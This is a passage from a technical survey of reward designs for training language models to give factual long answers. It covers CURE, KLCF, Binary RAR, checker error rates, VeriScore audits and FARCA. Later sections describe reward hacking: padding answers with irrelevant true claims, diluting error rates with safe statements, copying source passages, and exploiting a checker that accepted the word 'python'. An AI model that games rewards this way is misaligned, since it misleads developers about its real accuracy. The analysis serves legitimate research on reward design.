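In CURE, the model reasons about the question and then lists its claims, each with a stated confidence. Training has three stages:

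1. The model learns the format by imitation. GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, possible to check and faithful to the reasoning.
2. DPO trains the confidence scores, using pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidences.
3. GRPO applies the sum above. It updates only the words of the claims, which protects the confidence scores from the second stage.

After training, a program removes claims with a confidence below 0.8, and the model writes its final answer from the rest.

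During the third stage, a response earns −1 if its format is wrong or if it scores too low for relevance, verifiability or faithfulness. This penalty can be smaller than the one for errors. A well-formed answer with 4 supported claims out of 10 earns 4 − 6 = −2, so a model would do better by breaking the format. The earlier stages make this less likely because they raise accuracy before the sum is used.

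The table shows the share of claims that were supported after each stage for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | After format training | After confidence training | After training with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 78.1% | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| LongFact | 83.7% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Biography | 49.2% | 64.7% | 65.9% |

The sum added only 0.4 to 1.9 points, while confidence training added 4.4 to 15.5 points, probably because better confidence scores help the program remove the right claims. CURE therefore supports filtering claims by confidence more strongly than using the sum as a reward.

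CURE's lead over Chen and colleagues' method is also uncertain. Liu and Wang report that CURE scored 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on Biography, against 79.4% and 47.1% for the older method, but they copied the older method's scores from Chen and colleagues' paper. Even the original Llama model scored differently on LongFact in the two papers, with 74.5% in Liu and Wang's test and 60.0% in Chen and colleagues'. Compared with the starting scores in its own paper, CURE gained 15.7 points on LongFact and 20.2 on Biography, while the older method gained 19.4 and 21.2 in its paper.

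Liu and Wang varied ε from 0 to 1 and measured how many facts from a reference list each model covered. A value of 0.6 gave the best balance between accuracy and coverage. At 1, the model became too cautious, as expected from the formula, because a correct claim then adds nothing to the reward and a wrong one subtracts a point.

They also tried training accuracy and confidence together by adding 1 minus the Brier penalty to each claim's reward. About 95% of the confidence scores rose above 0.9. With groups of 16, the AUROC was 0.620, compared with 0.667 for the staged method.

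Liu and Wang blame the growing share of correct claims and the difficulty of learning confidence from a score for the whole response. The combined reward has another flaw, which they do not discuss. If the model states its confidence honestly, a claim earns an average of

q + 1 − q(1 − q) − 0.6 = q² + 0.4

This is positive for every q, so even a claim that is certainly false earns 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of 0. The added term cancels the penalty meant to keep doubtful claims out.

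### KLCF: a checklist of facts the model knows

Searching the web for every claim is expensive during training, and neither S nor T shows which facts an answer has left out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called KLCF.

Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting model generates eight answers to each question, and the claims in them are extracted and checked against Wikipedia. The supported claims, with duplicates and unimportant details removed, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small model that estimates, without searching, whether a claim is true.

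The reward then combines three scores:

- **Recall:** the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly.
- **Checklist precision:** of the checklist facts that the answer addresses, the share it gets right.
- **Truthfulness:** the small model's average score over all claims in the answer.

Smaller terms cover general quality, format and length.

A fact on a 20-item checklist adds 1/20 to recall, however good the rest of the answer is. A claim outside the checklist affects only the truthfulness average, so it raises the answer's factual reward only if it scores above that average. True but irrelevant claims therefore earn less than under a bonus that counts every supported claim. But a relevant fact missing from all eight sampled answers also adds nothing to recall.

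Li and colleagues tested different reward weights on Qwen2.5-14B, starting from the version trained only to predict text. The table shows results on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32. The last column is for LongFact and shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
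|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness, half each | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

The truthfulness score alone behaves like precision in the worked example. It made answers more accurate but cut recall almost in half. The checklist alone kept recall high without improving precision. The high win rates are weak evidence of how KLCF compares with other training methods, because the opponent was a text-prediction model guided only by ten examples.

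A simpler reward came close to KLCF in another test, which started from a version of the model already trained to reason. Li and colleagues combined FActScore, an older checker that measures precision, with a reward for the number of claims. They compared the methods by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On LongWiki, KLCF scored 0.651 and the simpler reward scored 0.610. The scores were closer on LongFact (0.692 for KLCF and 0.685 for the simpler reward) and on Factory, a set of difficult prompts (0.242 and 0.247). Most of the benefit on LongFact and Factory may therefore come from rewarding detail, with or without a checklist.

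KLCF's clearer advantage is speed. It scored a response in about 2 seconds, while FActScore and VeriScore each took almost 11 when all three ran their steps in parallel. Preparing the checklists and training the small model took about 20 hours, but later runs can reuse both. The method does not teach new facts, since its reward depends on what the starting model could already state.

### Binary RAR: a reward only for answers without contradictions

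*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses an all-or-nothing reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). Before training, a search finds up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a program selects the eight most relevant passages for each response, and Qwen3-32B checks whether the response contradicts them. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds a contradiction and 1 if it does not.

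A claim that the passages neither support nor contradict therefore incurs no penalty. This is more lenient than VeriScore, which requires support, and it lowers the risk of penalising a true claim because the search missed the evidence. It also leaves false claims unpenalised if they are ones that the passages don't address. Checking the whole response at once made training two to four times faster than checking each claim separately.

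The table compares rewards on Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the average over two sets of long answers. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to general requests.

| Training | Hallucination rate, long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| RL with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| RL with Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 |

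The two online rewards differed by only 3.1 points in hallucination rate, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 22.8% with VeriScore and by 1.4% with Binary RAR. Binary RAR's advantage in hallucination rate was larger on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the rate was 37.7%, compared with 46.9% for VeriScore.

Binary RAR also removed errors selectively. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Removing claims at random would have left only about 4 correct ones.

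The reward does not require those 8.6 claims. A response with no facts earns 1, and so does "I don't know" in answer to a short question. Attempting a short question therefore never earns more than declining to answer, yet the trained model attempted 45% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 73% of those in GPQA.

The KL penalty keeps the model from saying too little. In a test of different values of the penalty's weight, β, the model wrote short, uninformative answers at 0.001, but its answers stayed detailed at 0.003.

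### The case against partial credit

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* argues that graded rewards give a model too many ways to raise its score. A reward based on precision rises when the model adds easy truths or replaces specific statements with general ones. It can also change with writing style, which affects how the checker divides a response into claims. An all-or-nothing reward does not rise with such changes once a response is free of errors.

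The version of the paper presented at ICML 2026, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, adds a theoretical argument showing that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely but preserves the relative probabilities of error-free ones. Because of the form of the KL penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. All error-free responses get the same factor, so if one was twice as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards.

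A graded reward changes those proportions. With a β of 0.01, a difference of 0.1 between the rewards of two responses changes their relative probability by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A small reward difference caused by writing style could therefore determine which response remains likely.

Preserving the distribution does not preserve the average length. Suppose a model writes ten-claim answers half the time and two-claim answers the other half, and each claim has an 80% chance of being right. About 11% of the long answers and 64% of the short ones contain no errors. After ideal training with a weak KL penalty, only about 14% of answers would be long.

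The experiments give partial support to the case against grading. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tried three alternatives:

- VeriScore turned into a pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50% precision.
- The share of claims that the evidence did not contradict.
- A factuality rating from 0 to 10 for the whole response.

All three weakened general performance. The first is also a two-value reward, so using only two values does not by itself prevent the problem. The paper concludes that judging the response as a whole matters too.

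The VeriScore reward, as the paper describes it, has no relevance term, which may explain the large fall on AlpacaEval. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, rewarding precision alone also made the judge less likely to prefer the model's answers, and adding a relevance term reversed the effect. The fall is therefore good evidence against rewarding precision alone, but weaker evidence against graded rewards in general.

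### Why all-or-nothing rewards are sparse

The main objection to all-or-nothing rewards is that long answers rarely earn them. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has a 35% chance of being free of errors, but one with thirty claims has only a 4% chance. If thirty-claim answers were sampled in groups of eight, about 71% of the groups would contain no error-free answer and so provide no training signal. With an 80% chance per claim, 99% of the groups would provide none.

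Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* did not test the reward with DPO because the responses to too many prompts had identical scores.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter reward, which is 1 only if reference material supports every claim. Like DAPO, it replaces groups in which every answer gets the same reward, but the replacements will tend to come from easier prompts or shorter answers. The method subtracts points for poor formatting and for problems with information density, rather than using a KL penalty to preserve detail.

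Sparse rewards also don't indicate what a good answer should include. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) criticises a reward given only when the evidence supports the answer on these grounds. It adds a rubric, a list of points that each answer should cover, with most of the credit for the required points. Rewarding coverage of these points without a factual constraint made answers less faithful to the evidence. But a softer combination of the rubric and the factual constraint worked better on a new type of task than withholding all rubric credit whenever an answer contained unsupported content.

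### A test of both rewards in *Only Say What You Know*

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with Binary RAR and with a VeriScore reward that included detail and relevance terms, as baselines for their own method. The table gives precision and then recall for three of the models, averaged over five benchmarks. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the typical number for the benchmark, capped at 100%.

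| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 / 79.4 | 62.7 / 79.9 | 62.9 / 67.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 / 78.0 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.0 / 80.6 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 / 76.2 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 62.6 / 81.0 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 70.8 / 73.1 | 72.5 / 78.8 | 70.4 / 79.0 |

Neither reward changed precision by more than 2.5 points on any of the five models. Llama's answers contained many more supported claims after training, but their share of unsupported claims stayed about the same.

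The original results were very different. On biographies, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 76.2% to 45.8%. When Luo and colleagues tested it on the same model, the rate rose slightly, from 69.3% to 70.4%. The two studies used different checkers, but each used the same one before and after training, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Luo and colleagues may also have tuned the baselines less carefully than their own method. Even so, the results suggest that the benefit of both rewards depends heavily on the training setup.

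Both rewards made so little difference that the test cannot show whether graded or all-or-nothing rewards are better. Binary RAR had the higher F1 on three models and VeriScore on two, by less than 1 point each time.

A baseline that let the model refuse a whole question did far worse, lowering Qwen3-8B's F1 score from 65.6 to 30.2. Refusing discards claims the model would have got right along with the uncertain ones.

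Luo and colleagues trained models to choose which claims to include in an answer. They checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer so that it depended only on the reliable steps. Models trained to imitate about 5,000 of these examples learned to label their own reasoning and leave out of their answers what they labelled unreliable. Qwen3-8B's precision rose by 10.6 points, while its recall fell by 6.4 points.

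Luo and colleagues justify this selection with the same threshold rule as the sum, and prove a limit on the loss from poor estimates. If a correct step earns u₁, a wrong one loses u₂ and the estimated chance of being correct is off by at most δ, the average loss from a bad choice is at most (u₁ + u₂)δ per step. With 1 point for a correct step, a penalty of 1.5 and an estimate within 0.1 of the truth, the average loss is at most 0.25 points per step. In practice, they chose the threshold by trying several values, and moderate ones gave the best balance between precision and recall.

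## Checkers that label claims, and what their mistakes do to the reward

Many rewards for long answers are calculated from the number of supported claims, S, and the total number of claims, T. A checker has to produce both counts. Its labels are estimates, so the reward can penalise a true claim because the checker missed or misread the evidence, and it can also credit a false claim.

### One sentence through a checker

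Suppose a model writes this about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa: "She was born in Gisborne in 1944, sang at the Metropolitan Opera and has a voice like warm honey." A typical checker works in three steps.

1. A language model extracts the claims. It finds two here, her birth in Gisborne in 1944 and her singing at the Metropolitan Opera, and replaces "she" with her name so that each claim makes sense alone. It skips the comparison with honey, which is an opinion.
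2. A search retrieves text for each claim, from the web or from a fixed source such as Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads each claim alongside the retrieved text and labels it.

If the search results give her birthplace and birth year but don't mention the Metropolitan Opera, the checker reports S = 1 and T = 2, although both claims are true. With a penalty of 1, the sentence earns 0 points instead of 2.

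### FActScore and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of scoring long answers in *FACTSCORE*. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so they scored each piece of information separately. Their score, usually written FActScore, is the share of pieces that a chosen source supports. They measured support rather than truth because sources can conflict and users trust different ones.

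Human annotators compared biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia and gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3%. Min and colleagues then automated the scoring, and for each of the three models they tested, the best automatic version came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score.

An accurate average can hide many wrong labels. As a judge, ChatGPT labelled individual facts more accurately than a smaller Llama-based judge, but most of its errors were unsupported facts labelled as supported, so it overestimated the score. The smaller judge's errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so its average was closer to the human one for two of the three models. An accurate average is good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but in training each wrong label changes the reward for a particular response.

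Recent rewards mostly use VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed for a wider range of answers than biographies. It extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, fiction and opinions. An earlier method, SAFE, extracted everything, including "3.2 is a number". Annotators comparing the two preferred VeriScore's lists of claims 93% of the time. VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and gives the judge only the titles, links and short snippets of up to ten results. If the snippets don't confirm every part of a claim, it counts as unsupported.

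### Penalising missing support or penalising contradiction

To test VeriScore's labelling step, Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against their search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%) and contradicted only 9 (2.8%). The other 135 were inconclusive, usually because the results didn't mention some part of the claim. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" label.

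The table applies the simple sum, with a penalty of 1, to these 320 claims and shows how much the treatment of inconclusive claims changes the result.

| Inconclusive claims count as | Claims earning a point | Claims losing a point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (VeriScore's rule) | 176 | 144 | 32 |
| Neither | 176 | 9 | 167 |
| Right (only contradictions lose points) | 311 | 9 | 302 |

Better searching would settle only some of these cases. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators read up to ten pages from vetted sources for each claim. They found support for 48.6% of the claims and evidence against 13.1%, but 29.2% remained undecided, which usually meant that none of the three had found evidence either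 way.

Checkers are most likely to leave obscure facts undecided. One biography in Min and colleagues' study stated that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's, and the annotators wrongly marked the claim as unsupported. A reward that requires support would penalise a model for stating this fact, however high the model's confidence in it. A reward that penalises only contradictions would accept the claim, but it would also accept an invented newspaper job that no page mentions.

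Models also make more errors about obscure subjects. ChatGPT's FActScore was 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the least known, although thinner Wikipedia coverage may explain part of the gap. The two rules therefore differ most on the subjects where the model is least reliable.

Binary RAR applies the contradiction rule to whole responses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tested applying the rule to each claim and rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction. In that test, the model drifted towards true but less relevant statements.

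### Why checkers reject supported claims

Checkers also reject supported claims after finding the right passage. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims in peer reviews, includes a set of claims that are all supported. In a sample of 150 errors on this set, the search missed the relevant passage in 36% of cases. In about 55%, the checker had the right passage but required some detail, such as an exact count, to be repeated word for word.

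*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated the two problems by checking 293 claims twice with the same 9-billion-parameter model. The first check used small collections of evidence in which a search almost always succeeded. The checker still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and for 33 of them it had all the evidence it needed. The model gave no verdict on 15 of the 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but the program's consistency rules overturned it.

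The second time, they used full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate search methods, including an agent that chose its own searches, did not restore the lost accuracy. A developer therefore has to test searching and judging separately to know which one to improve.

Checkers may also make more mistakes on the claims that matter most. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones.

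### How labelling errors move the threshold

The effect of these errors on the sum reward, S − λ(T − S), follows from a short derivation. Suppose the checker marks a share a of true claims as wrong and a share b of false claims as right, and that these errors are random. A claim with probability q of being true is then accepted with probability

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b = b + (1 − a − b)q

Adding the claim raises the expected reward when this probability is above t = λ/(1 + λ), which rearranges to

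q > (t − b) / (1 − a − b)

The table uses illustrative rates of 0.2 for a and 0.05 for b. The last column gives the penalty that would restore the intended threshold.

| Penalty weight λ | Intended threshold | Actual threshold | Average reward for a certainly true claim | Corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.6 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | +0.4 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.86 |
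| 9 | 0.90 | none | −1.0 | 2.64 |

If the checker wrongly rejects one true claim in five, a claim that is certain to be true earns nothing on average at a penalty of 4, because the four points lost on one rejection cancel the points gained on four acceptances. Above that penalty, the best policy is to make no claims. The break-even penalty is (1 − a)/a, where a is the share of true claims the checker wrongly rejects, so it would be 19 if that share were only 5%.

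Gupta and Joshi (2026) use the same error model in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, mostly on mathematics and code. When the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, random errors multiply the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by 1 − a − b, so they mostly slow learning. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors.

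That tolerance does not fully carry over to the sum reward. Leaving out a claim earns 0 whatever the checker's error rate, so a checker that wrongly rejects true claims gives the model more incentive to say less.

When the reward is measured precision, S/T, random errors lower it, but they lower the chance that a new claim is accepted in the same proportion. Adding a claim therefore still raises the expected reward when q is above the answer's true precision. An all-or-nothing reward is much more sensitive to checker errors. If a checker requires support for every claim and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones, an answer with ten true claims passes only 11% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, which would be more plausible for a rule that penalises only contradictions, it passes 82% of the time.

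### Errors that depend on the claim

Real checkers make more errors on some claims than on others. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a checker that requires support rejects half of all true but obscure claims, and b is still 0.05, the threshold for such claims is 1.0 even at a penalty of 1. Training would then teach the model to leave out obscure facts that it knows well.

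Penalising only contradictions creates the opposite problem, because the checker accepts many false claims about obscure details. Suppose it rejects 2% of true obscure claims but accepts 60% of false ones. If an accepted claim earns 1 point and a rejected claim loses 1, a false obscure claim earns 0.2 points on average, so training rewards the model for inventing obscure details.

Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are even worse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

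A designer who knows the checker's error rates can correct for random errors by changing the penalty, as in the table above. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two more general corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One adjusts the reward so that its average matches that of an error-free checker. The other reweights the training updates and requires knowing only the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. Both improved training on reasoning tasks, and the second was more stable when errors were frequent. Error rates are harder to establish for claims in long answers, because the rates vary with the subject.

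### A human audit of VeriScore

The best available evidence on VeriScore's labels is an audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from long answers by six versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They saw search results for each claim but not VeriScore's label. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled. On those 203 claims, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

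These percentages measure how often VeriScore was right about the claims it accepted and the claims it rejected. They differ from a and b, which are the rates at which the checker mislabels true and false claims. Converting the percentages into a and b requires the share of claims that VeriScore normally accepts, which can't be estimated from the audit sample because the researchers deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims.

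In their main experiment, VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 of 27.6 claims in biographies by the untrained model. If the audit's percentages held there, it would have rejected about 32% of supported claims and accepted about 3% of unsupported ones. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of more general factual prompts, it accepted 19.9 of 29.4 claims, and the same calculation gives 15% and 9%. On these estimates, stating a fact known for certain would stop raising the expected reward at a penalty of about 2 in biographies and about 6 on the general prompts.

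These estimates probably understate how often VeriScore rejects true claims. The annotators used only the retrieved evidence and counted "cannot tell" as unsupported, so when the search failed to confirm a true claim, rejecting it counted as correct. The estimates also exclude the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably harder to label.

### Changing the evidence source

The researchers also rechecked the biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote long answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the number of supported claims per answer fell from 12.0 to 5.5. With a penalty of 1, the sum reward for the untrained model's average biography would drop from −3.6 to −16.6, even though the text is the same.

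Web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Most of the difference seems to come from facts that the Wikipedia articles omit. Changing the source also changed the ranking of the models, so a designer who picks a narrower source does more than make the test stricter.

Even the number of claims VeriScore extracts can vary between runs. When the researchers ran it twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

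### FARCA: giving unreliable labels less weight

A designer can estimate how reliable each label is instead of correcting for an average error rate. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) does this for facts in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. GPT-4o extracts the facts and records which words each one came from. A smaller model then scores how well the supplied Wikipedia passages support each fact. After rescaling, this score, r, runs from −1 to 1.

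They then remove the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and score it again. If the verdict rested on that sentence, the score should change. If it barely moves, the checker may have relied on irrelevant text or on how plausible the fact sounds. The size of the change, Δ, sets the weight of the label:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16)/0.2))

The median change in a sample of training data is 0.16. Suppose a fact scores 0.8. If removing the key sentence lowers its score to −0.4, Δ is 1.2 and the weight is 0.99. If the score falls only to 0.76, Δ is 0.04 and the weight is 0.35. In a pilot study with three checkers, human annotators more often judged labels correct when the change was larger.

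The total reward is 1 or −1 for the format, plus 1 or −1 for the final answer, plus the average of w × r over all the facts. The weights also adjust the advantage of the words that state each fact:

(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

Here A is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole response. When a wrong answer gives a response an advantage of −1, the words stating the fact still get an advantage of +0.79 if the fact's weight is 0.99. If the weight is 0.35, they get −0.36, which is closer to the advantage of the rest of the response.

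The method should also soften the penalty for true but obscure facts. If the passages never mention a fact, its score might be −0.8 both before and after the removal. The weight is then 0.31, which reduces the penalty from 0.8 to about 0.25. An invented fact that the passages don't mention gets the same reduction. The method can also reduce the weight of a correct label when two sentences support the same fact, because removing one of them barely changes the score.

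Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models and tested them on four hallucination benchmarks. The table shows the average score across the four.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewards for format and answer only | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| FARCA without reliability weights | 24.4 | not tested |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

Reliability weighting accounts for about 0.9 points of the gain on Qwen, modest evidence that it helps. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, was also 10 points higher than with GRPO, although the maths training used no factual labels. This suggests the two training runs differed in more than the quality of those labels. FARCA also needs relevant passages for every question, and its factual reward does not cover claims in the final answer.

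### The cost of checking during training

FARCA scores every fact twice, which adds work to an already slow process. One pass through Chen and colleagues' 4,000 training prompts, with four responses to each, produces 16,000 responses. Checking them one after another would take about 22 days at VeriScore's original speed of roughly two minutes per response, or 22 hours at five seconds per response.

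Chen and colleagues reached that speed by extracting claims from all sentences at once instead of one by one, running searches in parallel, and splitting the work among several copies of Llama 3.3 70B. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is another attempt to speed up VeriScore.

Human checking is not a realistic alternative at this scale. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, and their answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so labelling 16,000 responses would cost about $1.4 million.

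Collecting the evidence before training saves time but makes missed evidence more likely. For Binary RAR, the researchers searched once per prompt, using a reference response as the query, and dropped prompts with fewer than three usable pages. The stored pages may not cover claims that are not in the reference response.

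## How models exploit long-answer rewards, and an independent test of five methods

A model can raise its score on a long-answer reward without becoming more useful or accurate, even when the checker labels its claims correctly.

### Filler claims

Rewards that count claims give a filler claim as much credit as a useful one, because the checker never compares claims with the question. Chen and colleagues saw this early in their work when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

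The term in their reward that causes this is S/(T + 1), and the incentive is strongest when the model knows nothing about the subject. An honest admission contains no claims, so it scores 0 on this term. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, by Amatya, Setty and colleagues, gives the example of a request for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model admitted that it had no information but also wrote several sentences about garden designers in general, and scored 0.93 out of a possible 1. The relevance term, which should discourage such answers, adds at most 0.1.

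Filler also raises the reward when the model does know something. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. Adding seven true but irrelevant claims raises that to 15/18, or 0.83, which more than makes up for losing the relevance comparison.

Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this reward and used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant. They found irrelevant claims, or filler, in 36% of the trained model's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims. These results do not show that training taught the model to pad its answers. Its share of biographies with filler was at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. Its biographies contained about 1.1 filler claims each, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On the more general Alpaca-Fact prompts, the trained model wrote slightly more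 filler claims per answer than the untrained model, 4.4 compared with 4.0. The true numbers are probably lower, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels they checked.

Repetition can also raise the count of supported claims. In one response, VeriScore extracted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as separate supported claims.

A rubric reward is usually the weighted share of listed points that an answer covers, so extra text rarely lowers it. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a reward meant to fix this. The reward, FORK, combines coverage with a stricter form of precision, in which a sentence counts only if it is both correct and necessary.

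To decide which sentences are necessary, a language model matches them to rubric points. Each point has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that match it, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. Precision is the share of all sentences that pass both tests. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so it is low if either is low.

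The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. GPT-5.4 measured the win rate by comparing each answer with the original model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length compared with original | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 times | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with "necessary" and "correct" as extra rubric points | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 times | 4.3% |
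| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 times | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 times | 68.0% |

Adding two general points to the rubric barely helped, probably because the model could lose them and still earn credit for everything else. Rewarding a judge's overall preference gave nearly the same win rate as FORK but lower coverage. Necessity is harder for a model to judge than correctness. When the model that graded responses during training labelled 40 responses directly, its correlation with the majority verdict of three stronger models was 0.53 for necessity and 0.70 for correctness. FORK's shared credit is meant to make the necessity labels more reliable. When Ryu and colleagues removed the sentences that FORK marked as unnecessary, coverage hardly fell until 40% of all sentences were gone. With direct labels, coverage fell gradually.

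### Diluting the error rate

The same harmless claims can also reduce the penalty for errors if the reward subtracts the share of claims that are wrong. An answer with 3 wrong claims out of 20 has an error rate of 15%. If the model adds 20 safe statements, such as advice to rest and drink water, the rate falls to 7.5%, although all 3 errors remain.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical language model, calls this dilution and describes it as a weakness of such rewards, but does not measure how often models exploit it.

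Its remedy has two parts. The first changes how claims count. A program groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so paraphrases add nothing. Each remaining claim gets a weight w, which is its highest similarity to any sentence in the response. The penalty is then

(sum of w over refuted and uncertain claims) / (sum of w over all claims)

The grouping should stop a model from restating one safe fact many times. The weights protect less against varied filler because they are based on comparing each claim with the response, not the question. For example, advice to drink water gets nearly full weight if it has its own sentence.

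The second part multiplies the penalty by a number that depends on R, the response's score from 0 to 1 on a medical rubric:

multiplier = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(R − 0.85)))

The multiplier is about 0.01 when R is 0.75, 0.5 when it is 0.85, and 0.99 when it is 0.95. Errors therefore incur almost no penalty in a poor answer and almost the full penalty in a good one. This resembles starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves, except that the penalty depends on each response rather than the stage of training.

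The formula can give a better response a lower reward. If wrong claims make up a fifth of the total weight, a response with an R of 0.80 earns 0.78, but one with an R of 0.90 earns 0.72. The total reward always rises with R only if wrong claims make up less than 8% of the weight. In a version of the model trained without the factuality reward, 8.3% of claims were refuted or uncertain, so many responses may have been above that limit.

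On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with rubrics, the factuality reward still cut refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the benchmark score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a constant penalty reduced errors by about as much but severely lowered the medical score.

That comparison supports the new reward as a whole but does not test its two parts separately. It also provides little evidence about dilution, because the constant penalty made the model too cautious rather than leading it to pad its answers.

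### Copying from the supplied passages

A model that answers from retrieved passages can also raise its reward by copying them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. In one dataset with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote in their own words were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, the average reward rises from 0.88 for an answer entirely in the model's own words to 0.93 for a half-copied one and 0.98 for a fully copied one, even though the model's own writing is no more reliable.

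Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. They also tried two common safeguards, a KL penalty and a penalty proportional to the amount of copied text. In the table, an empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows the share of reference answers that appear in the response.

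| Training | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
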